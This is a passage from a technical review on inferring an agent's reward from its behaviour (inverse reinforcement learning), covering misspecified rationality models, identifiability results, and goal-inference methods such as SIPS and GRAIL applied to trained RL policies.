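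A wrong β does not change the order of policies, because behaviour depends only on the product of β and the rewards, so the error changes only the scale of the inferred reward. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a hypothesis space containing some reward that explains the observed policy perfectly. Neither assumption held in the earlier example, where the choice of β decided whether goal A or goal B was more probable. The observer had only five steps of data and two hypotheses with fixed action values, neither of which could be rescaled to fit. Most Bayesian inverse planning also compares a short list of goals, so a wrong β can still produce the wrong answer.

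Neither noisy model tolerates the other by the second standard, and confusing them can also violate the first. In the earlier example with three equally good routes, a maximum causal entropy agent favours the turn that keeps routes 1 and 2 open. Suppose route 3 were better than the others by 0.1. At β = 5 the bonus for keeping two routes open is 0.14, so the agent would still favour the turn towards routes 1 and 2. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann-rational model would wrongly conclude that route 3 is worse.

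The optimality model assumes that every action the demonstrator takes is one of the best available. If the demonstrator's policy isn't optimal, the inferred reward has the wrong optimal policies.

The condition in the first row of the table is the easiest for a trained network to satisfy. In every state, the network only has to give the highest probability to the action that is best for its own learned goal, and some probability to the others. It doesn't have to follow a softmax. This is plausible in situations that came up often in training, but much less so in rare ones. The second standard requires the softmax formula itself, which training does not enforce.

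### A wrong discount or wrong transitions

An observer also has to assume a discount and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three models is robust to an error in either, even by the first standard. The only exception for the discount is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next. For the discount, the proof requires only that potential shaping leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, and for the transitions, only that S′-redistribution leaves it unchanged. Most new rationality models are therefore likely to have the same weakness.

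In the three-state environment, assuming a slightly wrong discount can lead an observer to infer the wrong reward. If the potential in Middle is raised from 2 to 20, entering Middle earns 18, each step of waiting earns −2, and leaving earns −19. At a discount of 0.9, waiting forever earns −20 in total, so leaving is better, as it was under the original reward. At a discount of 0.89, waiting forever earns about −18.2, so the best policy is never to leave. If this is the agent's true reward and its discount is 0.9, an observer who assumes 0.89 will see it leave and infer a reward that makes leaving optimal at 0.89, whereas the true reward makes staying optimal at that discount.

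*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the assumed discount or transitions are wrong by any amount, however small, the error in the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The error is measured with a distance that ignores potential shaping, S′-redistribution and scale, and runs from 0, for rewards that order policies identically, to 1, for opposite rewards. A small distance guarantees that optimizing one reward loses little under the other, and Skalse and Abate regard 0.5 as very large. In 2023, they had presumed that a nearly correct discount would still lead to a nearly correct reward, and left the question for later work.

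They also proved a limit on transferring an inferred reward from one environment to another. Even with a perfect rationality model, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach 1 once the discount or the transitions change. S′-redistribution explains why. Suppose that in the new environment one action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an outcome that was impossible before. The old behaviour is equally consistent with a reward of −10,000 or +10,000 for that outcome, which would lower or raise the action's expected reward by 10.

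These worst cases depend on allowing any reward function. In the three-state example, an error of 0.01 in the discount changes the best policy only if the potential in Middle is above 11, and an error of 0.001 does so only if the potential is above 101. A prior that favours small or sparse rewards would make such cases improbable. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards can eliminate the counterexamples. For example, if only one transition carries a reward, a wrong discount does no harm because the discount doesn't affect which policies are optimal. Similarly, the transfer example requires a reward that depends on the next state.

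Skalse and Abate's theorem about small errors in the observed policy calls for similar caution. They proved that for any continuous rationality model, two policies can be almost identical while their rewards are almost opposite. The proof uses rewards very close to zero. An agent with such a reward chooses nearly at random, perhaps taking one action 50.1% of the time and the other 49.9%, so a tiny disturbance can reverse its apparent preference. A network that has learned its task well is unlikely to be this close to indifferent in the states that matter most, although it could be in states where its choice makes little difference.

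The theorems concern the discount and transitions that a trained network's behaviour reflects, so its developers may not know them, even though they chose the training discount and may have written the simulator. For example, a network trained in mazes where a certain door was always open may continue to act as if it were open after someone locks it. An observer who uses the true transitions would see its walk towards the locked door as evidence that it wants something near the door. The training discount may also differ from the one that best describes how the finished network trades early rewards against late ones.

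### Why simplicity cannot separate reward from rationality

All of these results take a rationality model as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot infer this model from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They describe an agent as a pair of a reward and a planner, which is any function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's competence and biases. A pair is compatible with the agent if the planner, given the reward, produces the agent's policy.

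Their first theorem is almost trivial. Any policy is compatible with any reward, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. So if nothing is known about the planner, even perfect knowledge of the policy rules out no reward. They also show that, as a consequence, whatever a machine does to serve the agent's unknown reward, there is some possible reward for which its loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could incur.

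Scientists normally deal with such excess freedom by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and name three compatible pairs that would score very well:

- A planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere. This is in effect a device model, a direct mapping from inputs to outputs with no goal.
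- A greedy planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner that minimizes immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else.

Adding one short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Adding a few short instructions to a program for the policy turns it into a program for any of the three pairs above, so all three are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The explanation a sensible person would give, with a recognizable goal and biases, can't be much simpler than these three, and Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be more complex.

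One short instruction to reverse the signs also turns a sensible planner and reward into an agent that has the opposite reward and reliably minimises it. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes an agent that wants to reach Goal from one that wants to avoid Goal and always fails as badly as it can.

One objection is that description lengths depend on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. The objection limits what they have proved, but it doesn't help an observer much, because choosing a language that favours sensible explanations requires knowing in advance which explanations are sensible.

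Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend another reply, which is to accept the result and supply the missing assumptions. They call these assumptions normative, and suggest that people must share many of them, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. An observer might assume that the planner is close to noisily rational, or learn the planner from separate cases in which the reward is known. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the rationality model and the reward in two separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, found that the approach has significant practical difficulties.

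Learning the planner from known cases looks more promising for trained networks than for people. Developers can train the same network architecture on a hundred different rewards and record the policy each one produces, whereas nobody can give a person a new reward function. If the policy changes with the reward, the planner that ignores the reward is a poor description of the training process. If the networks usually get more of whatever they were rewarded for, the sign-reversed explanation also becomes hard to defend. However, these experiments link training rewards to policies and don't show how a network gets from its learned goal to its actions. Some of the original ambiguity therefore returns when the learned goal differs from the training reward.

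### What several environments add

More varied observations can remove some of the ambiguity. As Armstrong and Mindermann explain, Amin and Singh (2016) divided the ambiguity in an optimal agent's reward into two parts. The first exists because adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which behaviour is optimal, so no experiment can remove it. The second comes from seeing the agent in too few environments. It disappears if the observer can see the optimal policy in a class of environments that includes every possible set of transitions.

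The three-state environment shows how a second environment can help identify an agent's reward. Suppose rewards depend only on the state and the action, so a move earns the same reward wherever it leads. The original and shaped rewards in the table above still predict the same behaviour, but a single run would show which is right if the move towards Middle instead failed and returned the agent to Start. Under the original reward, trying to reach Middle earns nothing, so the agent should go straight to Goal. Under the shaped reward, each attempt earns 1.8, so the agent should keep trying forever.

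This example depends on the restriction on rewards. If the 1.8 were a reward for arriving in Middle, a failed attempt wouldn't earn it, and the two rewards would have the same optimal policies in the altered environment too. Potential shaping in its general form preserves the optimal policies under any transitions, so changing the transitions can't reveal whether a reward has been shaped.

For agents with an entropy bonus, two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, as shown in earlier work summarized by Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their paper studies how to choose the environments so that few demonstrations are needed. The method first cycles through the available environments to roughly estimate the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment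 whose demonstrations should be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour in at least one of the available environments.

They tested it on sets of 100 mazes with 49 squares each. The mazes in a set had different walls but shared a starting square and three goal squares, with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. In each round the method chose a maze and received one demonstration in it. To score the inferred reward, the researchers computed the best policy for that reward in every maze and recorded the largest loss in true reward across the mazes.

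A version that skipped the initial cycle did as well after 20 demonstrations as simple rotation through the mazes did after 100. The full method caught up with this version after about 60 demonstrations. Both the full method and this version often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. Such mazes are informative because an agent that can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that none of the ordinary squares has any special value.

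The advantage depends on how the environments differ. In another experiment, Villin and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations from a set of ten random 20-state environments, then tested the inferred reward in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

| Choice of environment | Ten evenly varied environments | Ten unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active, without the initial cycle | 2.86 | 12.63 |
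| Active, with the initial cycle | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Simple rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the environments vary evenly, using more than one gives most of the benefit, and choosing among them carefully adds little. Careful choice matters more when some environments are near-duplicates and others are unusual. Villin and colleagues also proved that the loss in the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In a new environment, part of the loss may never shrink, because behaviour there can depend on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

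The demonstrators in these experiments were policies computed from the true reward with a known β, so they satisfied the method's assumptions by construction. Demonstrations from a trained network are usually easy to collect, so needing 20 instead of 100 matters less than it would with a human expert. The experiments are more useful for showing which environments to build, including ones where the apparent goal is out of reach.

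The harder condition for a network to meet is acting well for the same reward in every environment. The theory assumes that the demonstrator works out a new policy whenever the maze's walls move. A trained network applies what it has already learned, and in an unfamiliar maze it may fail to find a goal that it would pursue in a familiar one. An observer could mistake that failure for indifference to the goal. Retraining the network in each maze would restore its competence, but the retrained network might have learned a different goal. Additional environments also don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which already assumes that the observer knows the agent's complete policy. The observer still needs some assumption about the network's competence to interpret its failure in a new maze.

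## Simulated demonstrators with known departures from rationality

When the demonstrator is a programmed planner, the experimenter knows both its reward and its flaws, and can check whether the assumed rationality model caused an error in the inferred reward. Nobody can do this with people. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) points out that researchers would first have to infer their volunteers' reward functions, and that a wrong theory of human biases would distort that inference too.

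### Planners with one flaw each

Chan and colleagues started from value iteration, an algorithm that finds the value of every state by repeating the Bellman update:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

A rational planner applies this update with the true transitions and discount until the values converge, then takes the best action. Each flawed planner changes one part of the update, and a parameter sets the size of the change.

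| Planner | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Replaces the maximum with an average weighted towards better actions, and picks actions by the softmax formula |
| Illusion of control | Raises each transition probability to the power n and rescales, so likely outcomes seem more certain if n is above 1 and less certain if it is below 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | Exaggerates the probability of good outcomes or of bad ones |
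| Prospect bias | Compresses large gains and losses, and gives losses a different weight from gains |
| Extremal | Values the best moment of a trajectory instead of the total |
| Myopic discount | Uses a lower γ |
| Myopic value iteration | Stops after h updates, so rewards more than h steps away don't count |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply at first and more gently later |

They ran these planners in 20 random MDPs with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards with four possible values each, which gave 64 possible reward functions. The observer computed the exact posterior over these after 3, 15 or 30 steps, and was scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. An observer that spreads probability evenly over all 64 reward functions scores 4.16, and one that is certain of the true one scores 0.

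In the first comparison, the observer knew the planner's flaw exactly. For every type of flaw except prospect bias, at least one setting made the reward easier to infer than it was from a rational planner. After 30 steps, an optimistic planner was the most informative.

A rational planner often behaves identically under different rewards. In a small gridworld of slippery ice, the rational planner took a detour around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward was worth 1 or nothing. A planner that looked five steps ahead went for the nearer reward whenever it was worth anything, so an observer could tell from its route whether that reward was worth 1 or nothing.

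The effect also appeared in a driving simulation where a car has to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The four possible rewards differed in how much they penalized departures from a target speed. The planner merged in much the same way under all four when it looked seven steps ahead. When it looked three or five steps ahead, it left the road to overtake the front car if the speed penalty was large enough.

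| Steps the planner looked ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward | Similarity of a single best estimate to the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.44 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.25 | 0.350 |

The observer gives each of the four rewards a probability of 0.25 before seeing anything. The last column shows results from a second method, which returns a single reward. A similarity of 1 means that this reward's weights are in the right proportions. Chan and colleagues started the second method's search at the true reward, but with the seven-step planner the search still ended far from it.

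### The cost of assuming the wrong flaw

These gains depend on knowing the flaw. Chan and colleagues next gave the behaviour of every planner to an observer who always assumed a Boltzmann planner with β = 10. This mistake harmed inference far more than any flaw had when the observer knew about it. In some cases the posterior was worse than the prior.

Their example is a myopic planner in the gridworld, with one reward near the agent at the bottom and another further away at the top. A planner that looks at most four steps ahead doesn't count the top reward, so it goes to the bottom one. A Boltzmann planner would go to the bottom reward only if it were not much smaller than the top one, so an observer who assumes the agent is a Boltzmann planner concludes that the bottom reward is not much smaller.

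A simplified version shows how wrong the observer can be. Each reward is a whole number from 0 to 4, the observer initially considers all 25 combinations equally probable, and the agent chooses once between going up and going down, without slipping or discounting. The true rewards are 1 at the bottom and 4 at the top. At β = 10, a Boltzmann-rational agent would go down with probability 1/(1 + e³⁰), or about one in ten trillion. When the myopic planner goes down, the observer becomes more than 99.99% sure that the bottom reward is at least as large as the top one.

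| Assumed model | Probability of the true rewards | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None, prior only | 0.040 | 3.2 |
| Myopic, four steps | 0.044 | 3.1 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 0.004 | 5.6 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 10 | below 10⁻¹⁴ | 32.5 |

With the correct model, the observer learns very little, only that the bottom reward is probably above zero. The last row looks especially bad under log loss, which has no upper limit, so a single confident mistake can outweigh many good inferences. But the observer also ranks the two rewards in the wrong order, and no positive β would correct that.

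The assumed flaw doesn't have to be exactly right to improve the inference. When the observer assumed the right type of planner but the wrong parameter, the inference was still better in many cases than under the Boltzmann assumption. Confusing the two kinds of myopia also did less harm than ignoring myopia.

### When a small model error matters

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked what happens when the assumed model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the demonstrator's probability for an action and the model's, averaged over the demonstrator's actions. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Their observer chooses the single reward that makes the data most probable.

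They first showed that a tiny divergence can lead to the largest possible error. In their example, the demonstrator picks a number a between 0 and 1, and its reward is a^θ (1 − a)^(1 − θ), so a high θ favours high numbers. The observer infers θ by assuming that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. This assumption is correct except when θ is below 0.001. In that case, the demonstrator exaggerates the appeal of one tiny interval and chooses numbers there about a billion times as often as the model predicts.

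Suppose the interval around 0.99 is 10⁻¹² wide. A demonstrator with θ near 0 then lands in it about six times in 10,000, and the divergence is only about 0.01. If the observer sees only the action 0.99, the best fit under the assumed model is a θ close to 1, while the true θ is close to 0. Making the interval narrower shrinks the divergence further without changing either value of θ.

Hong and colleagues proved that such a demonstrator exists for any dataset in any environment with continuous actions. Someone who has already seen the data can construct one by placing the exaggeration exactly on the observed actions. In the example, 0.99 is the demonstrator's most likely choice only in the sense that the probability density peaks there. In 10,000 choices, 9,994 fall elsewhere and follow the ordinary pattern, so an observer who collected that many would infer a θ near 0 despite using the wrong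 model.

The second result of Hong and colleagues covers more typical cases. It assumes that the log-likelihood curves downwards at a rate of at least c as the reward parameters change, so that a single reward fits best and the fit worsens with distance from it. A reward at distance d from the best-fitting one then has an average log-likelihood at least cd²/2 lower. With plenty of data, the true reward's average log-likelihood is at most the divergence D below that of the best fit. For the true reward, cd²/2 is therefore at most D, so the squared error d² is at most 2D/c.

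The bound is useful only if c is reasonably large. Suppose an agent chooses between an action worth θ and one worth nothing, where θ is between 1 and 4, and the observer assumes β = 1. If θ is 4, the model predicts the better action 98.2% of the time. If the agent takes it 96% of the time, the divergence is 0.01 and the observer infers a θ of 3.2. The bound on the error is 1.1, because c is only 0.018 at this end of the range. The more reliable an agent is, the less its action probabilities change with the reward, so c is small for agents that have learned their task well.

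The curvature condition can also fail outright. Hong and colleagues give a nine-square grid in which going up from the centre is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so two separate ranges of θ explain the same move.

In three gridworlds used to test the theory, an agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a more dangerous route to a goal worth 3, and an observer had to infer the goal's value. Some demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip, which made them too willing to head for the goal. Others discounted future rewards too heavily and preferred the waypoint. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the divergence.

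They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. As more of this policy was mixed into the observer's model, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This is a favourable test because each change made the model more like the demonstrator.

All these experiments had only one unknown number, so potential shaping could not produce the ambiguities that Skalse and Abate's theorems on misspecification rely on. The results also do not contradict those of Chan and colleagues, whose observers made much larger model errors. In the simplified myopic example with β = 10, the divergence is about 30, compared with 0.01 in the two examples above, so the bound of 2D/c is too large to rule anything out.

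### Modelling plans that can fail

One remedy is to give the observer a better model of how planning goes wrong. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled an agent that plans only a little way ahead. It searches through a limited number of states, 38 on average, using a rough estimate of the distance to its goal. When it reaches that limit, it follows the partial plan it has found, and it searches again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

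Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each observed step, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the step well. It extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, so it never has to solve the whole environment for every goal.

One test used a maze with three gems, in which each key opens one door and is then used up. An agent whose goal was the blue gem ignored two keys it needed, spent its only key on the first door, and got stuck. SIPS ranked the blue gem as the most probable goal when the agent turned towards the first door, and still did so after the mistake.

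A Bayesian IRL observer with a Boltzmann model favoured the red gem. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gem 20 steps away is worth only 0.12 of its full value, so the model predicts that an agent seeking it will move almost at random. Purposeful steps are therefore evidence for nearer gems. Once the key was gone, the agent could not reach any gem, so all its actions had the same value and the posterior stopped changing.

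Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran larger tests in four environments, using demonstrators that followed the SIPS planning model with the same parameters. The table gives the share of these imperfect trajectories in which each method ranked the true goal highest based on the first three quarters of the steps.

| Method | Taxi (3 goals) | Keys and gems (3 goals) | Spelling with blocks (5 goals) | Network intrusion (20 goals) |
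|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPS | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Bayesian IRL | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Bayesian IRL, told which states to plan for | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Plan recognition | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing in two environments because its value iteration did not converge. When given in advance the states that the trajectories would visit, it did about as well as SIPS. The plan-recognition method assumes that a plan's probability falls exponentially with how much longer it is than the best plan. It performed best in three environments and tied for best in the fourth, but needed up to 30 times as much computation as SIPS.

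SIPS had the correct planning model, so its shortfall probably comes from using only ten guesses per goal. Most of these environments don't allow irreversible mistakes, so we can't learn much about failed plans from the table. The evidence on failed plans comes from a few hand-designed examples.

SIPS coped fairly well with demonstrators that planned in other ways. Its accuracy at the same point was as follows.

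| Demonstrator | Keys and gems | Spelling with blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that SIPS assumes | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Optimal planner | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five people | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Boltzmann-rational agent | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Planner that searches 8 states on average | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Assuming the wrong search budget for the last planner reduced SIPS's accuracy in the gem maze from 0.73 to 0.53. In the block environment, accuracy fell to 0.43 for a planner with a very poor estimate of distance. Telling SIPS about that estimate did not help, because the planner's behaviour was too random to reveal much about its goal.

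### Learning the likelihood from behaviour

The other remedy is to learn from demonstrations without specifying a flaw. In *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026), the observer collects demonstrations for each candidate goal and trains a separate policy to imitate each set. Given part of a new trajectory, the observer measures the average squared difference between the agent's actions and those each policy predicts, then picks the goal with the smallest difference. If the agent's actions are normally distributed around the predictions with a fixed spread, this is the same as choosing the goal with the highest likelihood.

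A learned policy can include habits that have nothing to do with reward. Elhadad and colleagues programmed an agent to go north and then east to reach one goal, but east and then south to reach another. A first step east is equally good for both goals, so a planner's Q-values don't distinguish them, but given the agent's habits, that step makes the second goal almost certain. GRAIL identified every goal correctly after seeing 20 to 40% of each path. A baseline that learned Q-values for each goal scored 0.3 to 0.5 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1.

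In another test, the agent made useless turns before each move. The table compares the Q-learning baseline with three versions of GRAIL. One copies the demonstrated actions, and the other two train an imitator against a classifier meant to distinguish it from the demonstrator.

| Behaviour and share of path seen | Q-learning | Copying | Adversarial imitation | Adversarial IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
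| Useless turns, 2 goals, 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Useless turns, 6 goals, 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Useless turns, 6 goals, 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Shortest paths, 6 goals, 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

GRAIL's advantage is clearest when the agent has odd habits and there are many possible goals. The estimates are rough because each run tested only three trajectories per goal. For six goals at 30%, the 95% confidence interval is 0.38 to 0.76 for Q-learning and 0.71 to 0.96 for copying. In the conference version, Elhadad and colleagues limit their conclusion to controlled environments with a closed set of goals.

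### Flaws that nobody wrote down

Another Lunar Lander test by Hong and colleagues is the closest of these experiments to the problem of trained networks. The demonstrators were neural networks whose training stopped early, so their mistakes came from incomplete learning instead of a programmed bias. The observer's model was a fully trained network of the same design that took the pad's position as an input. The error in the inferred position again rose gradually with the divergence. This is encouraging, but the observer knew how the demonstrators had been trained and had to infer only where they were trying to land.

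SIPS is harder to apply because many policy networks choose each action directly from the current state, without an explicit search. Such a network might use its key on the wrong door because it opened the nearest door throughout training. SIPS could mistake this habit for a short-sighted attempt to reach whatever is behind the door. Its results with people and optimal planners suggest that it can still rank a short list of goals when the planning model is wrong, but they don't show that it would explain a network's mistakes correctly.

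GRAIL doesn't need a theory of the network's mistakes, but it needs demonstrations labelled with the correct goal. Elhadad and colleagues used a trained network to control a simulated robot arm, with a known target for each demonstration, and added random noise to its actions. GRAIL's F1 score was up to about 0.4 higher than that of a baseline trained by reinforcement learning. Developers could produce similar data by training networks on each candidate reward, but the labels would identify the reward each network was trained on rather than the goal it learned. Habits may also differ between networks. If GRAIL learned from one network and was applied to another with the opposite route preferences, it would infer the wrong goal with high confidence.

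An observer who doesn't know the demonstrator's flaw can put a prior on several types of agent, just as it can put a prior on β. In the simplified myopic example, suppose the observer gives equal prior probability to the four-step planner and the Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10. After seeing the agent go down, the observer assigns the true rewards a probability of 0.029, compared with less than 10⁻¹⁴ under the Boltzmann assumption alone. The observer hasn't learned the rewards, but it hasn't ruled them out.

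Moving the agent would reveal that the Boltzmann assumption was wrong, which the original behaviour can't do because a larger reward at the bottom would explain it. If the myopic agent starts within four steps of both rewards, it goes to the top one, which contradicts the observer's conclusion that the bottom reward is larger. An experimenter can run the same test on a trained network by varying its distance from each possible goal, even without knowing in advance that the network is short-sighted.

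## How well rationality models fit policies trained by reinforcement learning

Since a trained network's mistakes come from its training, the training algorithm gives the first clue to which rationality model might fit.

Most policy networks that choose among a few actions end in a softmax layer, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. This layer alone doesn't make a policy Boltzmann-rational, because it can produce any set of nonzero probabilities if the network outputs their logarithms. Boltzmann rationality also requires these numbers to be β times the values of the actions, with the same reward and the same β in every state.

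### Training that rewards randomness

Entropy-regularized training rewards the agent for being unpredictable. In each state the agent receives its usual reward plus 1/β times the entropy of its action probabilities, and it maximizes the discounted total of both. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous control problems such as moving a robot's joints, uses this objective.

The exact optimum is a maximum causal entropy policy, for a reason that a single decision makes clear. If the action values Q are fixed, the agent has to maximize

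Σ π(a) Q(a) − (1/β) Σ π(a) log π(a).

Increasing the probability of action a changes the objective at a rate of Q(a) − (1/β)(log π(a) + 1). At the optimum this rate is the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting probability from one action to another. So log π(a) equals βQ(a) plus a constant, which gives the softmax formula.

Consider the earlier decision between actions worth 1.0 and 0.8. With the entropy bonus included, the softmax policy at β = 5 is worth 1.063, always taking the better action is worth 1.0, and choosing each action half the time is worth 1.039.

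The optimal total for one decision is the state's soft value, V_soft. Using it as the value of the next state gives the maximum causal entropy model. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows that the resulting equations have exactly one solution for each β if the discount is below 1. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, prove that, for any expected reward achievable in an MDP, the most random policy that achieves it is a maximum causal entropy policy for some β.

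SAC only approximates this optimum. For example, if its network outputs a single bell-shaped distribution over steering angles, it can't represent an agent that passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability and rarely steers straight at it.

Rewarding an agent for acting randomly can also make it look as if it is pursuing a goal. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, simulated an agent that received no external reward and maximized only the entropy of its future actions. It moved through four rooms, each with a food source, and used one unit of energy per step. When its energy was low, it headed for food with little or no randomness, because an agent without energy has no choices left. The maximum causal entropy model can explain this behaviour with a reward of zero everywhere,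 but an observer who assumes the Boltzmann-rational model would have to conclude that the agent values food.

### PPO, early stopping and greedy choice

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another widely used algorithm, also often includes an entropy bonus. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this bonus is usually an auxiliary term in the training loss, whereas entropy is part of SAC's central objective. The usual PPO bonus rewards random action choices in the current state, but PPO estimates the value of future states from the ordinary reward alone.

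This changes the policy that training converges to. Repeating the argument above with a bonus of size c gives action probabilities proportional to exp(Q^π(s, a)/c), where Q^π is the ordinary value of an action if the agent then follows its own noisy policy. This is the same softmax, with β = 1/c, but the values differ from those in both standard models. They account for the reward the agent will lose through future mistakes but include no bonus for its future randomness.

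Suppose an agent can end the episode with a reward of 1.0, or move on to a second decision between rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, with no discounting and β = 5. All three models predict the same probabilities at the second decision, but different ones at the first.

| Model | Value of moving on | Probability of moving on |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with an entropy bonus, at convergence | 0.946 | 0.43 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 1.000 | 0.50 |
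| Maximum causal entropy | 1.063 | 0.58 |

An observer who assumed that the PPO agent followed the maximum causal entropy model would infer from its behavior that moving on has a penalty of about 0.12, although it has none.

Even this third formula describes only the policy that training would eventually converge to. With c = 0.01, β is 100, so an action worth 0.15 less than the best one should occur about once in three million choices. A few million training steps are too few for the network to learn such a low rate, so how often it makes its rarest errors depends mostly on when training stopped. Many implementations also rescale PPO's estimates of how much better one action is than another in each batch of data, and then c no longer determines β in units of reward.

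When actions have upper and lower limits, a program can measure entropy before or after it squeezes the action into the allowed range. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) finds that this choice measurably affects the policies PPO learns.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Boltzmann rationality does not model learning. The paper instead models a learner that applies the softmax formula to its current estimates of the action values, which approach the true values over time. The total error in a state may grow with the number of visits, but more slowly. If it grows with the square root of that number, for example, the average error might be 0.1 after 100 visits and 0.01 after 10,000. A network that stops learning early can therefore be accurate on its usual route and badly wrong a few squares away, so the same β would not fit both places.

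Developers may also remove the randomness after training by making the agent always take the most probable action. A network that gave two actions probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 then takes the first every time, which makes a slight preference look strong.

Agents that explore by the ε-greedy rule depart from the softmax in another way, because the ratio between the probabilities of two actions can change when other actions become available. Pitis points out that the softmax keeps this ratio fixed. The ε-greedy agent described earlier, which acts at random a fifth of the time, takes the better of two actions 90% of the time and the worse 10%, a ratio of 9 to 1. If a third action better than both becomes available, the agent takes each of the original two about 7% of the time, a ratio of 1 to 1.

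### The missing direct test

A direct test would take a trained network whose goal is known, compute the action values for that goal, fit β in some states, and compare the predicted action probabilities with the network's own in other states. Nobody appears to have published such a test for networks trained by reinforcement learning.

Two recent papers come close to testing how well a Boltzmann (softmax) model fits policies trained by reinforcement learning. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) tests deep Q-networks, which learn action values directly, on two small grid tasks, but it measures the gap between training and deployment rather than the fit of a Boltzmann model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits a Boltzmann model, but to language-model agents.

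MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that could be used to test this fit. They find the β at which the maximum causal entropy model best predicts an agent's actions, then take the model's log probability for those actions and subtract the log probability that random guessing would achieve. In their example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives an average log probability of −0.50, and guessing between two directions gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. The best β is easy to find because the score has a single peak, where the model's policy earns the same expected reward as the agent's.

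A model can fit well and still score low. The mouse scores far below the maximum of 0.69, even though the model predicts its probabilities perfectly. To measure fit, an analyst would also need the shortfall. This is the difference between the model's log probability and the one that the agent's own policy achieves, and it is zero for the mouse.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a windy gridworld with a cliff, using optimal policies and ε-greedy ones with ε from 0.1 to 0.9. The score fell towards zero as the policies became more random, as it should. These policies were not trained networks, so the results don't show how well the formula describes a trained network.

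### Networks choosing between two objects

The closest evidence on trained networks concerns their choices between objects. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO in random mazes of 64 squares. Each agent saw the maze as an image and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other step. There were 12 possible goal objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

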